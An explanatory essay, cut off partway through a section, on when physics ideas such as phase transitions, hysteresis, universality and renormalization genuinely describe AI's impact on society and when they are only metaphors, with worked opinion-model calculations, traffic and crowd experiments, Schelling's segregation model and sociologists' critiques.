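# When phase transitions and other physics concepts describe AI and society, and when they are only metaphors

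## What physicists mean by a phase transition

In physics, a phase transition is a change in the collective state of a system of many interacting parts that happens at a definite value of an outside condition, such as temperature. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level, and iron stops being a magnet at about 770 °C. Since the 1970s, physicists have applied the mathematics behind such changes to voters and crowds, and later to markets, in fields called sociophysics and econophysics. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now also say that AI will push society through a "phase transition", a "tipping point" or a "critical threshold". Sometimes they mean something that a person could measure and use for prediction, but often they mean only that the change will be large or fast.

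Emad Mostaque, who founded the AI company Stability AI, describes a short period in which the rules of civilization change. In *The Thousand-Day Window* (2025), the introduction to his book *The Last Economy*, he writes, "This is not speculation. This is a phase transition." His central estimate for the period is roughly a thousand days, which would end in the spring of 2028 if counted from the book's publication in August 2025, a date given by the transcript site The Singju Post. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review essay that finds the book fascinating but deeply flawed, lists the phases he has in mind as economies built on land, then labour, then capital, and now intelligence.

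Mostaque compares the change to a pot of water that heats for a long time and then boils. In his account, people can turn down the heat before that moment, but afterwards the water becomes steam whatever they do. A physicist would want to know what measurable quantity changes at the transition and what corresponds to the heat. Mostaque bases his estimate on curves of AI capability, cost and adoption, which could correspond to the heat, but his introduction doesn't give a quantity that corresponds to the state of the water. Boiling is also reversible, since it stops when the cook turns off the stove, and steam condenses on a cold lid. Physics does have points of no return like the one he describes, but showing one requires a slightly more complex example.

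### A group with two opinions

Statistical mechanics is the branch of physics that works out how a large collection behaves from the rules its parts follow. Its simplest model with a phase transition is the mean-field magnet, or Curie–Weiss model. Each atom points up or down and responds to the average of all the others, not to particular neighbours (hence "mean-field"). The model can be applied to people almost unchanged. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the physics of opinion, write two opinions as +1 and −1, as physicists do for the two directions of an atom. A built-in advantage for one side, such as being the status quo, corresponds to an external magnetic field. They acknowledge that allowing only two options may look like a physicist's oversimplification, but reply that many psychological models do the same.

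Take a group of N people who each hold opinion A or opinion B. Let m be the lead of A over B as a share of the group, so that m = (N_A − N_B)/N. An even split gives m = 0, unanimity gives 1 or −1, and a 60–40 split gives 0.2. Every so often a random member looks at the whole group and chooses afresh, taking A with probability

½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through zero with a slope of one. The majority force, β, sets how strongly members follow the majority; at β = 0 everyone chooses at random, with even odds. The bias h is shared by all members and is positive if it favours A. In a magnet, β corresponds to the inverse of temperature, so heating a magnet is like weakening conformity. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) found in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*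 that the formula fits the choices of AI agents that see one another's opinions, so it is more than an analogy in at least one case.

Leave out the bias for now and start from a 60–40 split. With β = 0.8, the next member to choose takes A with a probability of 58%, a little under the 60% who hold it already, so the majority erodes. With β = 1.5 the probability is 65%, and the majority grows. The group comes to rest only where people's choices reproduce the split they are looking at, which is the condition

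m = tanh[β(m + h)].

With h = 0 and β = 0.8, the only solution is m = 0. If such a group starts at 93–7, a lead of 0.86, and everyone repeatedly reconsiders at the same time, the lead falls to 0.60, 0.44, 0.34, 0.27 and continues towards zero. At β = 1.5, a lead of only 0.10 grows to 0.15, 0.22, 0.32, 0.44 and levels off near 0.86. If B starts ahead, the group settles near −0.86 instead. The even split still solves the equation at β = 1.5, but it is unstable because even a small lead for either side grows.

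The transition happens at β = 1. When the group is close to evenly split, each round of reconsidering multiplies a small lead by roughly β, so the lead dies out if β is below 1 and grows if β is above 1. Physicists call m the order parameter, the one number that summarizes the collective state. They call β a control parameter, the quantity whose gradual change brings on the transition. As β passes 1, each person becomes only slightly more conformist, but the group goes from having no settled majority to having one.

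This transition is continuous, meaning that the lead grows from zero without a jump. It is 0.17 at β = 1.01 and 0.33 at β = 1.04. Near the threshold, the group becomes very sensitive to small biases. If everyone has a bias of h = 0.01 towards A, the group leans towards A by 0.01 at β = 0.5, 0.04 at β = 0.8, 0.09 at β = 0.9 and 0.27 at β = 0.99. The susceptibility is the ratio of such a response to a very small bias. For β below 1 it equals β/(1 − β), which grows without limit as β approaches 1. Chance fluctuations grow with it, because small random changes also have a larger effect when the group is this sensitive.

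Recovery from a disturbance also slows down. The lead shrinks to about a third of its size in 1/(1 − β) rounds, which is 5 rounds at β = 0.8 and 100 at β = 0.99. The blog essay *Pinning down the origins of Critical Slowing Down* attributes this to the system's energy landscape, where the valley that normally pulls the system back becomes almost flat near a continuous transition. Researchers seeking early warnings of collapse in markets or ecosystems often look for this slower recovery.

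### Jumps that do not reverse

Suppose β stays at 1.5 and the group has settled on B, at m = −0.86, when every member acquires a slight bias towards A. At h = 0.10 the group does not switch. It moves only to about m = −0.75, where one member in eight holds A even though everybody privately leans towards it. Physicists call such a state metastable: it lasts, though another state is more stable. The equation also has an unstable solution at m ≈ −0.32, which marks the threshold for switching. If chance or persuasion raises A's share above about a third, the group moves to an A majority; otherwise it slides back to B.

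There is a largest bias that the trapped state can withstand, and De Marzo and colleagues derive it in a few lines. Turn the equation round so that it gives the bias that would hold the group at a given lead:

h = arctanh(m)/β − m.

For a group stuck on B, m is negative and this h is positive. The trapped state exists only while the actual bias is no larger than the maximum of this expression. At the maximum the slope is zero, which gives 1/[β(1 − m²)] = 1, or m² = 1 − 1/β. For β = 1.5, m² = 1/3, so m = −0.577. Substituting this into the expression for h gives 0.577 − 0.658/1.5 = 0.138, so a state opposed to the bias survives at β = 1.5 only while |h| stays below about 0.14. Repeating the calculation for other values of β gives the spinodal line, the boundary beyond which such a state cannot persist. The limit is 0.02 at β = 1.1 and 0.27 at β = 2, so stronger conformity can keep a group on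 the option its members prefer less, even against a stronger preference for the other.

At the line, the trapped state and the watershed merge and disappear. An increase in h too small to notice then causes an abrupt transition, in which the group goes from m = −0.58 to m = +0.92, or from about a fifth supporting A to 96%. Removing the bias does not undo this. The group stays with A at h = 0 and switches back only when the bias reaches −0.14, in the opposite direction. Physicists call this dependence on history hysteresis, and Mostaque's pot example depends on it. Hysteresis makes a change hard to reverse but not impossible, and the exact bias needed to reverse it can be calculated from the equation.

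So one small model has both a continuous transition and an abrupt one, depending on which control parameter changes. Popular accounts tend to describe only the abrupt kind. Orange Pill Wiki's *Phase Transitions*, an anonymous page, describes AI's effect on the value of software companies as "not a metaphor but a phase transition observable in the data". It defines phase transitions as discontinuous, but gives the example of a magnet losing its magnetism when heated, which is the textbook continuous case.

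The spinodal line is sharp because every member responds to the average opinion of the whole group. If members respond only to their neighbours, a small patch of the favoured opinion can form by chance and spread from its edges, which ends the trapped state before the system reaches the line.

### Why a strict transition needs infinitely many parts

A group of 50 at β = 0.8 has no settled majority in theory, but at any given moment it will often have a majority. Chance alone typically moves the lead about 0.3 away from zero, which is a 65–35 split. In a group of 5,000, chance typically moves the lead by only 0.03. The large leads in the small group are a finite-size effect, behaviour that arises because a group is small and that fades or shifts as the group grows.

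Small size also makes the transition less sharp on the other side of the threshold. At β = 1.5 with no bias, a finite group eventually switches its majority, because a long enough run of unlikely choices carries it through an even split to the other opinion. The average wait for a switch grows exponentially with the number of members, and at this value of β every 20 extra members multiply it by about ten. A committee may well switch, while a group of a thousand would take an extremely long time. Because the wait is finite for any finite group, the average lead over unlimited time is exactly zero at β = 1.5, as it is at β = 0.8.

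For any finite group, the long-run average of the lead is a ratio of two finite sums whose terms all vary smoothly with β and h, so it cannot have a kink or a jump. The rounded bend becomes a sharp corner only in the limit as N grows without bound, so a phase transition in the strict sense exists only in that limit. In a cup of water, which holds about 10²⁵ molecules, the rounding is far too small to detect, but it matters a good deal with thirty councillors or fifty AI agents. This suggests a practical test, which is to measure the same change in groups of several sizes and see whether it sharpens as they grow.

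### Universality

Just above β = 1, the lead is close to √[3(β − 1)], so quadrupling the distance from the threshold roughly doubles the lead, as with the figures of 0.17 and 0.33. The power in that relation, here ½, is called a critical exponent. The susceptibility also has one, since it grows as 1/(1 − β).

Critical exponents matter because they depend on so little of a system's detail. If the same people are placed on a square grid and each responds only to the average of four neighbours, the threshold moves from β = 1 to about 1.76. On a triangular grid, with six neighbours each, it is about 1.65. The exponent of the lead is 1/8 on both grids. In three dimensions it is about 0.33, whatever the lattice. Experimenters find the same value in fluids at the pressure and temperature where liquid and vapour stop being distinct, even though a fluid and a magnet have almost nothing in common at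 the molecular level. This is an example of universality, the finding that physically different systems behave identically near a critical point because most small-scale detail stops mattering. Systems that share a set of exponents form a universality class.

The explanation starts with the growing sensitivity near the threshold. In a system whose parts interact with their neighbours, the distance over which the parts' states are correlated also grows without limit there. Patches of agreement then come in every size, and averaging over large enough regions removes every detail except the number of dimensions, the range of influence and the symmetry between the system's states. Some physicists hope that the details of individual people average out in the same way.

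The pattern of contact does not average away. If people stand in a line and each responds only to the two beside them, a large group never forms a lasting majority at any finite β. The position of a threshold is not universal either, as the two grids show, so universality does not help predict when a society will tip, which is usually what people want to know.

### Changes that resemble a phase transition

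Several other things produce sudden or S-shaped curves, and writers on AI regularly give them the same name.

The concept closest to a phase transition is a bifurcation, a change in the number or stability of an equation's solutions as some quantity in it varies. The two-opinion equation has one at β = 1 and another at the spinodal line. A bifurcation does not require many interacting members. A bent ruler that snaps from one curve to the other has a threshold and hysteresis, and can be described with a single variable. The two-opinion case counts as a phase transition because its equation comes from the behaviour of many members who influence one another, and becomes exact as their number grows. Slow recovery also appears near bifurcations in one-variable equations, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two.

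An epidemic threshold is closer to a phase transition than it looks. If each case infects on average R others in a population with no immunity, outbreaks die out when R is below 1 and can take off when it is above 1. In the simplest model, the share z of people who eventually catch the disease satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz). At R = 0.8 the only solution is zero, while at R = 1.5 there is also a solution of 58%. This equation clearly resembles the two-opinion equation, and physicists do count some models of spreading as phase transitions. But the influence here runs only one way. People who recover with immunity do not catch the disease again, there is no rival state to be trapped in, and finding that R exceeds 1 shows only that chains of infection grow. Starnini and colleagues make a similar distinction for behaviour that spreads socially. They see the same peer pressure in it as in opinion change,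 but still treat it as a distinct field.

S-shaped adoption curves are even less like phase transitions. The most common one, the logistic curve, comes from a rule in which the rate of new adoption is proportional to both the number of people who have adopted and the number who have not. This rule has feedback but no threshold, since any starting level above zero leads to full adoption. The curve also plots adoption against time, which is not a control parameter. An S-curve can even appear when people don't influence each other, if a falling price drops below one household's limit after another. *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* (2026) models the autonomy of AI systems and their embedding in infrastructure as logistic curves, multiplies the two, and places a "paradigm transition" where the product crosses a set value. The product of two smooth curves is smooth, and a lower set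 value would make the transition come earlier without any change in the world.

A curve can be steep without having a phase transition. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models how human capability declines as people come to depend on AI, and reports a "sharp phase transition" at an AI capability of about 0.85. The curve falls fastest there, with a slope of 12, but any smooth curve that drops from one level to another has a steepest point. In the two-opinion group at β = 0.923, below the threshold, the lead also responds to the bias with a slope of 12, and no value of the bias produces a jump. The reported curve has 50 points, spaced 0.01 apart. Computing it on finer grids would test whether it jumps, because the measured slope would keep rising at a true jump but settle at a finite value on a smooth curve. The model's threshold stays between 0.82 and 0.92 when its other settings change, but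 the steepest point of a smooth curve could be that stable too.

### Four readings of the claim

A person who calls AI a phase transition for society may be making any of four claims, which require very different evidence.

1. Sudden change. Something is changing much faster than it used to. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) uses the term in this way, for "rapid but still governable shifts", and the headline of Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026), a Time report on alarm inside the industry, need mean no more. The evidence is a named quantity, dated measurements of it and its ordinary rate of change for comparison. The choice of quantity can decide the answer. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports on a race to build self-improving AI, with the caution that an explosion of intelligence inside the laboratories could take far longer to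 transform daily life.

2. A threshold caused by feedback. Past a certain point the change drives itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes social norms like this: the more people follow a norm, the more others take it up, and beyond a "critical mass" of adopters it goes on to spread to everyone. To support the claim, someone has to measure the feedback and show that small pushes die out below the threshold and run away above it. Mostaque's version adds that there is no way back, so it also needs evidence of hysteresis, a case where people restored the old conditions and the old state did not return.

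3. A collective transition of many interacting parts. This is the two-opinion group. It requires an order parameter, a control parameter and separate evidence that the members respond to one another, and the change should sharpen as the group grows. The main rival explanation is a common cause. If h rises, everyone may move to A because each person now prefers A, and a poll of the lead alone cannot distinguish that from conformity. Orange Pill Wiki's case for software rests on a trillion dollars of market value that vanished within months. Investors who watch one another could produce such a fall, but so could investors who each read the same news about the cost of writing code and sell on their own.

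4. Membership of a universality class. Society would then share its critical exponents with some known physical model. Researchers would have to measure those exponents over a wide range of distances from the threshold, in groups of different sizes, and find that they match the model's while rival classes do not fit. Orange Pill Wiki lists universal exponents among its key ideas and gives no values for any. Its own example would be an odd place to look for them, because universality in this sense belongs to continuous transitions, and the page insists that the fall in software was abrupt.

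## The view that large groups follow the same laws whatever their members are like

The idea that people's differences cancel out in large numbers is older than the physics of phase transitions. In the nineteenth century Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer and statistician, described how births, marriages and crimes recur at steady rates although nobody can foresee any single one. He called the study of these patterns social physics. Auguste Comte independently proposed a "physique sociale" before he coined the word sociology. Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026) recall in *Social Physics*, a manifesto by 22 researchers, that James Clerk Maxwell in turn drew on the regularities of large populations when he built the statistical theory of gases.

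Rates can be steady even when people do not influence one another. If each of a million people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of marrying this month, there will be about 1,000 newlyweds, give or take 30, even if no couple influences another. Modern social physicists make the stronger claim that when people do influence one another, their collective behaviour depends very little on who they are.

Serge Galam, who coined the word sociophysics, was among the first to argue from universality that large groups follow the same laws whatever their members are like. In *Sociophysics*, Galam, Gefen and Shapir (1982) modelled a strike. They acknowledged that a human being is far more complicated than an atom and that no two people are alike, but still hoped to place social groups in universality classes that physicists already knew. Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007) made the argument general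 in *Statistical physics of social dynamics*. They conceded that physicists' models of society are usually too simple to describe any real situation, but argued that in most situations a model with the right symmetries, number of dimensions and conservation laws can still reproduce the large-scale behaviour.

They also acknowledged that physicists had done too little to test such models against data. Starnini and colleagues, whose review succeeds theirs, have far more data and still see "stunning macroscopic regularities" in society, including patterns in the distribution of votes that recur across elections. Galam goes further in *Sociophysics* (2008), a review of his own models, which he credits with predicting several political results, among them France's rejection of the European constitution in 2005.

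Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, a physicist at the investment firm Capital Fund Management, compares an economy to a fluid. The equation for the flow of water has the same form as the one for air, because only a few features of the molecules affect the flow at large scale. He writes in *The (Unfortunate) Complexity of the Economy* (2009) that "for large systems details do not matter much". His example in *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) is a restaurant whose customers like a full room. Each customer has a different maximum price, which rises by J as the room goes from empty to full. If J is large enough, the restaurant can be crowded or nearly empty at the same price, depending on history.

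If the customers' limits follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of €10, the two outcomes become possible once J exceeds about €25. If the limits are spread evenly over a range with the same standard deviation, J has to exceed about €35. Both populations show the same kind of behaviour, but at different thresholds. Bouchaud looks for behaviour that is robust in this way instead of trying to forecast, and he acknowledges that there is "no smoking gun" yet, meaning that the data haven't clearly confirmed a precise prediction from such models.

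H. Eugene Stanley, who coined the word econophysics in 1995, looked for such regularities in companies. He and his colleagues thought that more and less regulated economies might resemble different universality classes, according to a 1996 passage quoted in *Fifteen years of econophysics* (2010). *Scaling behavior in economics*, which Stanley, Luís Amaral and others published in 1997, found that growth rates vary less among larger firms, following a power law. For US manufacturers the exponent was about −1/5, so growth varies about a quarter as much among firms a thousand times larger. If large firms were collections of equal, independent units, the exponent would be −1/2 and growth would vary only about 3% as much. The same relation held for firms with quite different products, which the paper likens to universality. But *Universal fluctuations in growth dynamics of economic systems* (2017)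 points out that models of weakly interacting or even non-interacting units predict similar results, for example when the units are very unequal, so the exponent alone is poor evidence of a collective effect.

### How renormalization removes detail

Physicists trust the argument from universality because of renormalization, a method of repeatedly averaging over small scales. Kenneth Wilson, who won the 1982 Nobel Prize for this work, illustrated the method with a rough calculation that takes two lines of algebra.

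In one model, each square of a very large chessboard holds one person, who has opinion A or B. Each person feels a pull of strength K towards the opinion of each of the four people on adjoining squares, and a pull of strength L towards that of each of the four diagonal neighbours. When L = 0, this is the square grid of the previous section, and K is a quarter of the majority force β. Different values of K and L describe different kinds of people, such as those who listen only to the people on adjoining squares and those who listen to everyone around them.

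Now stop keeping track of the people on black squares, and average over all the opinions they might hold. The people on white squares still form a square grid, turned by 45 degrees and coarser by a factor of √2. Two of them who had a black-square neighbour in common remain linked, because that neighbour responded to both and influenced both. When the pulls are weak, each shared neighbour contributes a link of about K². The closest remaining pairs shared two such neighbours and also had a direct diagonal pull L, while the next closest pairs shared one. The pulls on the coarser grid are therefore

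K′ = 2K² + L and L′ = K².

We can repeat the same step on the coarser grid, removing half the remaining people each time. If people listen only to their four nearest neighbours and K starts at 0.38, the pulls fade to nothing, and distant people end up with unrelated opinions. If K starts at 0.40, the pulls grow and one opinion takes over. The threshold is K ≈ 0.392. For people who listen equally to all eight neighbours, the threshold is different, with both pulls at about 0.244. Starting each group at its own threshold gives the following results.

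| Rounds of averaging | Four neighbours: K and L | Eight neighbours: K and L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.392 and 0 | 0.244 and 0.244 |
| 1 | 0.307 and 0.154 | 0.362 and 0.059 |
| 2 | 0.343 and 0.095 | 0.322 and 0.131 |
| 3 | 0.330 and 0.118 | 0.338 and 0.103 |
| 4 | 0.335 and 0.109 | 0.332 and 0.114 |

Both groups are moving toward K = 1/3 and L = 1/9, a fixed point that the averaging leaves unchanged. Near it, any deviation has two parts. One part, which contains what distinguished the two groups, shrinks to about 0.39 of its size and reverses sign in every round. Physicists call such a quantity irrelevant. The other part measures how far a group is from its threshold and grows by a factor of 1.72 per round. The critical exponents come from growth factors like this one, so both groups have the same exponents.

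Wilson's version drops the longer-range and four-way pulls that the averaging also creates, so its numbers are inaccurate. The exact threshold for four neighbours is 0.441. For the exponent of the distance over which opinions are correlated, Wilson's version gives 0.64, but the exact value is 1. Calculations that keep more of the pulls correct the numbers without changing the argument.

The calculation also shows that a slight shared bias towards A grows under averaging instead of dropping out. Near the threshold it nearly doubles in each round, so anyone applying the method to people has to account for even a mild common preference.

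*Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* (Villegas and Meloni, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to a model closer to social life. Players either cooperate or defect, and tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. They play in pairs in one version and in threes in the other. The control parameter is the payoff to a cooperator whose partners all defect. On a triangular grid, cooperation survives above a payoff of 0.038 in pairs and 0.262 in threes, a sevenfold difference. At those thresholds, the probability that a single cooperator still has descendants falls with time as a power law, with exponents of 0.44 and 0.45. The known value for directed percolation, a universality class of spreading processes that can die out for good, is 0.4505. Villegas and Meloni needed grids of up to 4,096 by 4,096 players and hundreds of millions of runs to establish this. They showed that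 group size does not affect the exponents in their model, but the study had no human participants. The share of cooperators needed at the start for cooperation to take hold is not universal, and they could reproduce it in a rival model only by matching the equations term by term.

### Can a false model explain?

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice built a philosophical account on this reasoning in 2014. One of their examples was a lattice gas, in which imaginary particles hop between the points of a grid and collide by simple rules. No real fluid is made of such particles, but on a large scale the model flows like one. Batterman and Rice argued that such a "minimal model" explains the fluid's behavior because a separate demonstration, by renormalization or something like it, shows that the model and the fluid belong to one universality class and that their differences in detail don't matter.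 They denied that the usual explanation, that the model is accurate about the few causes that matter, was enough.

Marc Lange replied in 2015 with two main objections. First, belonging to the same class is a symmetrical relation, so if it lets the lattice gas explain water, it should also let water explain the lattice gas, which seems backwards. Second, he argued that the account may turn out to be the same as the one it was meant to replace. The demonstration shows that certain features, such as local interactions and the conservation of momentum, are sufficient for the behaviour. Both the model and the fluid have those features, so the model seems to explain the fluid in the ordinary way, by accurately representing what matters.

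Rice (2020), in *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors*, makes the more modest claim that when a false model and a real system belong to the same universality class, this justifies drawing conclusions about the system from the model, but is not by itself an explanation. This weakens Lange's first objection. Lange's second objection matters less for anyone who wants to use a model of society, since on either account someone has to show that the society has the relevant features and that those features are enough.

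Rice's own example is the Eden model, in which a cluster grows when a randomly chosen empty site next to it fills up. Researchers have applied it to bacterial colonies, forest fires and the growth of cities. The model belongs to the Kardar–Parisi–Zhang class, whose conditions include that growth at a site depends only on neighbouring sites, that deep gaps fill in quickly, and that the noise has no long memory and no extreme events. A bacterial colony might well meet these conditions. A city with a new motorway or a green belt fails the first condition, because a planning decision can change what people build many miles away. Margaret Morrison raises a related doubt about economics in *What Does Econophysics Explain*, where she asks how much physicists' models can explain when their agents have zero intelligence and interact at random.

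### Traffic jams and dense crowds

The best evidence for this view comes from the physical movement of people, as in traffic. Drivers often meet jams with no accident or roadworks at the front. *Traffic experiment reveals the nature of car-following* (2014) describes a long dispute about the cause of these jams. Some traffic engineers held that every jam is caused by a bottleneck, and that nobody had looked far enough to find the ones behind these jams. Some physicists thought that the density of cars alone could cause a jam.

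In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues in Japan tested this by removing every bottleneck. They put 22 cars on a flat circular track 230 metres round, evenly spaced, and had them drive at about 30 km/h. The cars circulated smoothly at first. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) reports that a jam appeared by itself after roughly ten minutes. The jam then travelled backwards round the ring. *An accident?* (2008), the press release for the experiment, attributes the jam to tiny fluctuations that set off a chain reaction.

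In a model that members of the group had helped to develop in the 1990s, each driver has a preferred speed for every gap to the car ahead and adjusts towards it at a rate a. A small slowdown grows as it passes back from car to car if the preferred speed rises by more than a/2 for each extra metre of gap. For drivers who adjust their speed over about one second, this threshold is half a metre per second for each extra metre. In the model, a driver's age, mood and destination matter only if they change a or how steeply the preferred speed rises with the gap.

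Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, then varied the density, which is necessary to show a phase transition. They had 52 students take turns driving between 10 and 40 identical cars around a 314-metre circuit inside the Nagoya Dome, a baseball stadium. Traffic flowed freely with 25 cars or fewer and jammed with 28 or more, although at 28 to 30 cars both free and jammed flow occurred at the same density. That puts the threshold between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre, just below the 0.096 of the 22 cars in the 2008 experiment. The threshold on a Japanese expressway is about 0.025 cars per metre, but traffic there moves three times as fast and needs about three times the spacing. Adjusted to the circuit's speed, the expressway threshold is a comparable 0.075. The jams also moved backwards at about 20 km/h in both places.

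These numbers come only from the warm-up runs and the second day. In the main sessions of the first day, with 20 to 40 cars, fluctuations in speed did not rise with density, and Tadaki and colleagues left those sessions out. The drivers had apparently been extremely cautious. That fits the car-following model, since caution changes how drivers respond to a gap, but it also means that a change in the drivers' behavior changed the traffic, even with the same cars and track.

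Dense crowds are a stronger case because they contain thousands of people. Gu, Guiselin and colleagues (2025) filmed the opening of the San Fermín festival in Pamplona in four different years for *Emergence of collective oscillations in massive human crowds*. More than 5,000 people filled a square about 50 metres by 20, and the density rose steadily to around six people per square metre. When it reached 4.0 ± 0.5 people per square metre, about half an hour before the opening, groups of several hundred people abruptly began to drift together in slow loops. In the densest crowd, each loop took about 18 seconds. Nobody was leading the groups, and clockwise and anticlockwise loops were equally common.

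Gu and colleagues explain this with the conservation of momentum, the confining walls, an unusual kind of friction and arguments from symmetry. They make no assumption about how individuals decide where to step, and say that none is needed, just as describing the flow of water requires no model of molecules. They also tested the theory on other crowds. When security staff split the Pamplona crowd in two after the opening, each half oscillated faster, as it should if the period depends on the width of the space. Footage of the 2010 Love Parade in Duisburg, where people died in a crush, showed the same motion at about eight people per square metre, and the frequencies from all these crowds agree after correction for width. This is about as close as the study of people has come to Bouchaud's fluid. But the people in the Pamplona square could hardly move of their own accord. Kertész and colleagues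 note that people's movement becomes more particle-like as density increases, so the theory's success at six people per square metre is little evidence about people who can walk away.

### Schelling's neighbourhoods

People choosing where to live have much more freedom. The economist Thomas Schelling modelled this choice in 1971, partly by moving coins around on a board. Two groups occupy some of the squares, and people are content if at least three of their eight neighbours belong to their own group. Anyone else moves to an empty square that suits them better.

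A mixed arrangement can satisfy everyone if the groups alternate like the colours of a chessboard, since each person then has four neighbours of their own group, all on the diagonals. In a random half-and-half mixture, though, 14% of people with eight neighbours have fewer than three of their own group. Another 22% have exactly three, so they become discontented if one of those three leaves. Each departure can cause others, and people who move tend to settle where their own group is already numerous. In simulations where people want about a third of their neighbours to be from their own group, the share typically ends up at 70 to 80%.

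Schelling's model supports part of the social physicists' view, because the outcome is far more extreme than anything the members want and can't be inferred from their preferences. It gives less support to the claim that details don't matter. If people insist that more than about 80% of their neighbors be like them and move at random, they rarely settle, and the board stays mixed. A segregated city is also weak evidence for the model's mechanism, because strong prejudice would produce the same map. Kertész and colleagues name discrimination, zoning, wealth, violence and policy as further causes, and conclude that minimal models "reveal possibility; they do not allocate responsibility".

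### What the argument requires

The averaging works only in groups with many members. Each round on the chessboard halves the number of people, so a population of a million allows about twenty rounds, while a committee of thirty allows fewer than five. The 28 cars in Nagoya were enough to show that a jam is a collective effect, but far too few to measure an exponent.

It also needs the rules of interaction to stay fixed. The calculation holds K and L constant while opinions change, so it has no meaning if people change whom they listen to as quickly as they change their opinions. The students in the Nagoya Dome changed their driving overnight. People may also change their behaviour when they learn of a prediction about it, which is one of the main reasons critics give for thinking that physics is unsuited to studying society.

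Finally, someone has to show that the details are irrelevant. In 1982, Galam and his colleagues could only hope that they were. The manifesto he signed in 2026 is more cautious, asking researchers to state the conditions under which a regularity holds "rather than announcing universality from one platform or population". It also calls for special care in applying renormalization to society, because aggregating people usually loses information. In the chessboard example, K′ and L′ capture most of the influence that the people on the black squares had on everyone else, because none of those people mattered more than another. If one of them owns the town's newspaper, two numbers are not enough, and anyone making the argument has to show that the newspaper's influence shrinks from round to round, as the diagonal neighbours' influence did.

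## The view that society is the wrong kind of thing for physics

Some critics think that people differ from atoms in ways that averaging cannot remove. Several made this case in August 2026 in the journal *Sociologica*, in a debate about whether AI will give sociologists the general laws that Comte hoped for. Marres (2026) introduces the debate in *Social Physics, or the Interpretative Turn?* by asking whether social science should look for patterns, as physics does, or interpret a subject that is unlike anything in nature.

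Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) argue in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI* that physicists and anthropologists mean different things when they call society complex. Physicists mean systems complexity, in which the parts follow simple rules but their combined behaviour is hard to work out, as with thousands of ants in an anthill. Schelling's neighbourhoods and the two-opinion group are complex in this sense. Anthropological complexity is the difficulty of understanding what people are doing, because an action can have several meanings, which vary from place to place and change when someone tries to define them.

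Törnberg and Uitermark compare the physicists' picture of society to three-dimensional chess, which is very hard to play but has fixed rules. They think society has no such rules. Nations, markets and religions exist only while people believe in them, and people can notice a regularity a scientist has found and stop following it. They conclude that there can be no social laws in the strong sense. They add that social physicists have produced nothing comparable to the periodic table since Comte's day.

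Pardo-Guerra (2026), in *Machine Demons*, attacks the ideal of prediction. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being who knew the position of every particle and the forces on it, and could calculate the entire future. Comte wanted only regular relations between phenomena, without their ultimate causes, though he expected a theory to organize them. He chose the name "sociology" to distance himself from Quetelet, whose statistics he thought lacked such a theory. Pardo-Guerra argues that machine learning produces regularities like Quetelet's, which researchers then present as if they had Laplace's equations. A program that predicts incarceration rates from the features of a neighbourhood has found a pattern, and the researchers add the idea that those features drive the rates.

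Jensen criticizes sociophysics in *The politics of physicists' social models* (2019). He is a physicist in Lyon who had spent 15 years applying theoretical physics to society, as he told CNRS News in *Why Society Cannot Be Modeled* (2018). One of his examples is a model of cities in which congestion alone makes new centres of employment appear as the population grows. The model fits data for about 9,000 US cities, but firms also like to be near one another, and shops near their customers, and the data are too noisy to show which cause matters most. Several causes may also have to combine. He gives the example of a strike, which may start when an employer introduces new technology while wages stagnate, or when it cuts overtime and outsources work. Stagnant wages alone would not cause the strike, and it could start even while wages were rising, so a model with a single control parameter would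 leave out much of what matters.

Attempts to predict social outcomes give the critics some support. *Modeling Social Systems* (2025) discusses the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used the same data to predict how children's lives would turn out. Their models only narrowly beat a simple baseline. This counts against Laplace's ideal, but physicists who study large groups do not try to predict single lives. Economic growth is a fairer test because it sums the activity of millions of people. Jensen reports that economists' models with hundreds of variables do little better than a null model, which simply assumes that next year's growth will equal this year's. Those are not physicists' models, though, so their poor results mainly show how hard the problem is.

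### People act on meanings

Calculating the lead m in the two-opinion group requires counting the people who hold opinion A. Suppose A is support for regulating AI, and some supporters are thinking of children's chatbots and others of weapons. The count then combines different opinions, and m may change only because people have come to associate "regulating AI" with something else. Pardo-Guerra draws on the philosopher Ian Hacking, who observed that people change in response to the categories others put them in, whereas a stone's mass stays the same when someone weighs it. Pardo-Guerra thinks more data does not solve this problem. Many machine-learning systems learn from examples that people have labelled, and the labels already contain judgments about which category each example belongs in.

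He therefore regards AI as a better instrument, like a stronger telescope. He thinks it would transform social science only if it led to new concepts that research communities could validate, and if a theory connected the patterns to mechanisms.

One reply is that a model can leave meaning out on purpose. *Pluralistic Modeling of Complex Systems* (2010) defends simple models that ignore the content of norms and opinions, because an effect is easier to understand with few variables. Crowds and traffic show that this can work. Gu and colleagues could explain how the crowd in the Pamplona square swayed without knowing why anyone was there, even though the festival means a great deal to the people who came. Törnberg and Uitermark accept that the laws of physics apply to people insofar as they occupy physical space.

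Researchers can measure a crowd's density from film, but to measure an opinion they have to interpret what people say or do. The argument from meaning is stronger against models of opinion than against models of crowds. It does not rule out either kind of model, because researchers can check whether people understand a question in the same way, and whether they still do a year later. Schelling's model has a different weakness. It takes two groups and their preferences as given, and Törnberg and Uitermark say these are what a serious study of segregation would have to explain.

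### People respond to the model

People can also read about a model and act on it. Törnberg and Uitermark write that in a physical system, "the components do not read the papers written about them". *Counterperformativity*, by MacKenzie and Bamford, describes a case from finance.

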